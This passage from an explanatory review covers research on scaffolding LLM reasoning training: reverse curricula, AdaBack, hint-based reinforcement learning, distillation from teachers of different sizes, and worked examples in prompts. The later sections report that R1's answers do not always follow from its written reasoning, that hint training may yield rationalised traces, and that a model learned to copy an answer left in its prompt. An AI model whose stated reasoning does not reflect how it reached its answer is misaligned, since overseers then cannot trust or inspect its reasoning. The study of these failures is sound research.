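| Only the problem, with no earlier stages | 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008 | 6% |

The benefit grows quickly with the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 0.5 chance of getting each one right, a model starting from the problem would need about a million attempts for one success, while a model that has fully mastered the later steps needs about two at each stage. Only one step is new at each stage, so the final answer also indicates whether the model got that step right. Backward fading has students practice in the same order, starting with the last step.

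Xi and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 2 7B on eight tasks in mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first trained every model to imitate the solutions. Imitation alone gave an average accuracy of 60.2%, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 61.5%. Moving the starting point back in stages gave 62.8%. Mixing all the starting points from the beginning of this training gave the best result, 65.6%.

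Withdrawing help in stages added only 1.3 points, and abandoning the stages added another 2.8. The staged model's accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new stage began, and Xi and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages. Removing the easiest starting points from the mixture made little difference, perhaps because a prompt that stops just before the answer leaves the model too little to work out. Removing the hardest ones hurt performance the most.

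### When the order matters

Gradual withdrawal did much better on an artificial task in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025). The model receives 16 bits. For each one, it writes a bit of its own choice and then the parity of all the bits so far, both given and chosen. It can choose any bits, but all 16 parities must be correct, so random guessing succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts.

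A 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 training examples learned only the output format when it first imitated solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning. With Amani and colleagues' method, AdaBack, which initially showed it most of each solution, the model learned the task in under 700 training steps. With Xi and colleagues' mixture, it had still not fully learned the task after 16,000 steps.

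AdaBack works here because the model can experiment with the last pair of bits. By trying both values of the bit it chooses, it can find that changing this bit changes the correct parity. Each parity depends on three bits (the new given bit, the chosen bit and the previous parity), so the model then has only two left to identify. After learning the last pair, it can do the same with the pair before.

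This contrast did not appear in school mathematics. With a model of the same size, the mixture solved 41.5% of GSM8K problems and AdaBack solved 39.2%, though on the harder DeepScaleR problems AdaBack solved 9.0% and the mixture 6.6%. Amani and colleagues suggest that withdrawing help gradually matters most when solutions have many steps and easy starting points are rare.

AdaBack also sets the amount of help separately for each problem. If the model's average reward on a problem falls below a threshold, the next prompt shows more of the solution; otherwise, it shows less. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In two of the tests, the researchers rewrote GSM8K problems in base 7 or joined them in pairs.

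| Training | GSM8K (%) | Base 7 (%) | Pairs (%) | DeepScaleR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement alone | 63.7 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 72.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| AdaBack | 73.3 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 10.6 |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 70.7 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 12.5 |

AdaBack's large advantage over reinforcement alone comes mostly from having solutions to learn from at all. Imitating the same solutions before reinforcement gave nearly as large an advantage, and a slightly larger one on base-7 problems.

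### Helping only after failure

Newer methods often begin with no help and add some when the model fails. In Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, the researchers divide each solution into N segments. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model sees one more segment next time, and if any attempt succeeds, it sees one fewer:

g → min(g + 1, N) after failure, and g → max(g − 1, 0) after success

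where g is the number of segments shown. This is closer to productive failure, which Phan and colleagues cite, than to fading, because the model attempts the problem before it gets any instruction.

When an attempt with a hint earns a higher reward than every attempt without one, the method trains the model to write that attempt from the problem alone. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests after this training, compared with 19.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 18.6% after LUFFY, which adds expert traces to reinforcement learning. The model trained for only three rounds, the first without hints. If training followed the general scheme, the hints could contain half a solution or all of it, which is too large a step to call gradual.

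A simulation by Phan and colleagues gives clearer evidence. Each problem required several difficult decisions, and the supplied solutions were systematically wrong about three of the eight kinds of decision. The model solved none of the hard test problems after ordinary reinforcement learning and 12.8% after training on the flawed solutions. With Phan and colleagues' own method it solved 99.5%, although the method accepted only about seven hinted attempts per run. When the full solution stayed in the prompt throughout training, the model learned to copy the answer, and its accuracy fell to chance once the solution was removed.

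*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) also uses the beginnings of human solutions to guide a model without training it to imitate them. Without this help, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a standard training set. The method raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 48% to as much as 58%, but the lower figure is from before the training, so part of the gain could have come from ordinary reinforcement learning. *POPE* also doesn't test gradual withdrawal, because the hints stayed the same length and the model practised on the same problems with and without them.

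Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems slowed progress on hard ones, because training kept improving answers the model could already produce. Ran-Milo and colleagues had found that easier problems helped a great deal. Qu and colleagues used different competition questions as their easy problems, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues used shorter versions of the hard ones. A partial solution also shortens the problem the model needs to learn.

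Other methods differ mainly in when they give hints. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them only when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward. According to *ADHint* (2025), showing the same share of every solution makes training unstable, and the model seems to memorise superficial features of the hints. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives hints at critical steps and withdraws them on a fixed schedule. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as 32-billion-parameter baselines, but the models differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of the hints.

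Success with a hint is useful only if it carries over to the problem without one. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower limit on how much must carry over:

success without the hint ≥ (success with the hint) × e^(−ρ)

Here ρ is the average of log [P(attempt | problem, hint) / P(attempt | problem)] over correct attempts. It measures how much the model relied on the hint. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with a hint and ρ is 1, it must already succeed at least 29% of the time without it. If ρ is 5, that minimum falls to 0.5%. A hint that reveals the answer may therefore produce many rewards without teaching the model much.

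### Do small models need simpler reasoning?

Scaffolding changes how much help a model gets as it learns. Developers can also choose different training text for different models, as teachers do for students who know different amounts. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One comparison was between long reasoning traces and short derivations, and another was between solutions from a teacher model with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

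| Student | Long traces (%) | Short solutions (%) | Large teacher (%) | Small teacher (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short solutions than from long traces, and the smallest also learned more from the small teacher. Training the 3B student on one long trace for every four short solutions raised its score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone.

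The best material depends on the learner, as in expertise reversal. But in expertise reversal novices benefit from extra help, whereas the weaker models here did better with less text. One could reply that the short solution may be the better counterpart of a worked example, because a long trace includes wrong turns and second thoughts. The results would then agree with expertise reversal. They are a poor test of it because whether they agree depends on which text counts as more helpful.

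A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues compared students only after training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added the same models' scores from before training and found that training had made most of them worse. The gap between long and short traces therefore largely reflected how much each kind harmed the students.

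Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where students had more to learn from their teachers. They also let each teacher use every problem it had solved, instead of only those both teachers had solved. Weaker teachers still had an advantage with the smallest students on 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped. Short traces had a similar advantage on only 2 of 10. So the effect of teacher size is common, but trace length may matter much less than it first appeared to. When one teacher was far better at a task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's.

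They also found that one remedy proposed in earlier work had appeared to help largely because its settings resulted in fewer updates to the student's parameters. A fair test of mixing long and short traces therefore requires the same number of updates in each run being compared.

Length limits may explain part of the remaining gap, because a small model may learn to reason at length without learning when to finish. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained three students with about a billion parameters or fewer on solutions from teachers that the researchers could adjust between long reasoning and short answers. In 41 of 54 comparisons, the students scored lower than they had before this training. Accuracy rose as the training solutions became shorter, mostly because fewer of the students' answers reached the length limit.

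### Worked examples in the prompt

A worked example can also go in the prompt, without any training. This used to be a standard way to improve reasoning. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five models that already write long traces, giving them DeepSeek-R1's solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. AIME has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell for every model and also on a set of graduate-level science questions.

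The models sometimes copied a constraint without adapting it. In one problem, no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The example had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied it to this problem.

Another case is less convincing. Wang and colleagues say that a model copied the number 18 from an example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions of a number divisible by 22 must each add up to 18. That conclusion is correct if the number uses each of the eight digits once, though the model may have failed to justify it. The two sums total 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11, and the only possible difference is zero.

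*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. Examples, or an instruction to think step by step, improved accuracy in 72% of cases. However, the models did suspiciously badly without help. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces solved only 29.4% of MATH problems, although an ordinary Qwen model of that size has scored 71.2% on a sample of the same test. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter model stopped to reconsider an average of 414 times per problem. With examples, the average fell below three and accuracy rose from 10% to 43%. The examples probably stopped it from endlessly repeating itself, which is useful but has little to do with learning a method.

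For models to show expertise reversal, the same examples would have to help weaker models and hurt stronger ones. The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models of similar size with and without three successful solutions in the prompt.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
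| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| MiddleMatch (finding information) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |

On each of these tests, the model with the lowest score gained most. This did not happen on the other two tests, where the examples lowered all three scores or raised all three slightly. A low score can also mean that a model doesn't know the expected answer format, and an example would correct that without teaching it any reasoning.

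*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Changing the examples in the prompt while keeping them correct reduced accuracy most for smaller models and harder tasks. The weaker models were more easily misled by poorly matched examples and did not need examples more than stronger models did.

### Does the model use the steps it writes?

Most of these studies mainly measured accuracy, while Kim and colleagues looked for changes in a student's parameters associated with long, reflective writing. Neither kind of result can establish whether a model's written reasoning determined its answer. That would require a test such as changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes. This matters because many of the students and examples came from R1, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1's answer doesn't always follow from its written reasoning.

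In one hint method, the quantity ρ measures how much an attempt depends on the hint, but not how much the answer depends on the attempt. Another, *SCOPE-RL* (2026), breaks a problem into smaller questions, hides their answers from the model, and rewards it for answering them correctly in order. This checks some intermediate results, but a model could answer every smaller question correctly and still reach the final answer in some other way.

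Hints could make traces less faithful. In Phan and colleagues' method, the model may see part or all of a solution as a hint while writing an attempt, then learn to write the same attempt without the hint. If the hint gave away the answer, the attempt may be a rationalised trace, and the method would not detect this because it checks only whether the attempt earned a higher reward.

Removing steps from the model's own writing also makes its reasoning harder to inspect. The multiplication network still answered correctly after its written steps had disappeared, but researchers found the partial products only by examining its activations, and they knew which products to look for. When a large model works on an unfamiliar problem, nobody may know what the unwritten steps should be, so a reader couldn't inspect the reasoning even if it were sound.

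### How far does the human analogy go?

Psychologists explain the benefits of worked examples and fading mainly by the limits of working memory, since a student who searches without success may be too overloaded to learn. For reverse curricula, the rarity of reward is enough to explain the benefit. When a model fails eight times, it gets no information about which attempt was better.

Too much help can leave it equally uninformed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts don't all earn the same reward is

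1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% when p is 0.5, but only 6% when p is 0.0081 and 8% when p is 0.99. A model that nearly always succeeds with a hint therefore learns little from using it. Extra help is similarly redundant for advanced students, though the arithmetic implies wasted training, not harm. The harm in these experiments came from copying either an answer left in the prompt or an example that didn't fit. Among the physics students who studied worked examples in the 1980s, the weaker ones tended to copy, whereas here copying affected models that were already good at reasoning.

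Pretraining is a closer counterpart to prior knowledge. AdaBack gave no benefit when a model had apparently already learned the material, and in Li and colleagues' experiments a small model specialised in mathematics handled long traces better than a general model of the same size. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of prior knowledge more directly by training a 5-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools. Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics at that level but did little for more advanced problems, even when that training included them.

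However, the model didn't learn skills in the order schools teach them. It was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, although children learn single-digit division first. This is a reason to adjust help to a model's success on each problem, as AdaBack does, instead of following a textbook's sequence.

The third possible parallel is between students who explain solutions to themselves and models that learn from their own attempts. In both cases, producing the reasoning seems to work better than receiving it. The causes may differ, since a student notices gaps by explaining, while training a model on its own text changes its parameters less than training it on an expert's would. The model's solutions also need to be checked. When Phan and colleagues stopped checking hinted attempts in their simulation, the model did about as badly as one that imitated the flawed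 solutions directly. A geometry tutor also checked students' explanations, but it checked the reason they gave for each step, while the model's reward depends only on its answer.
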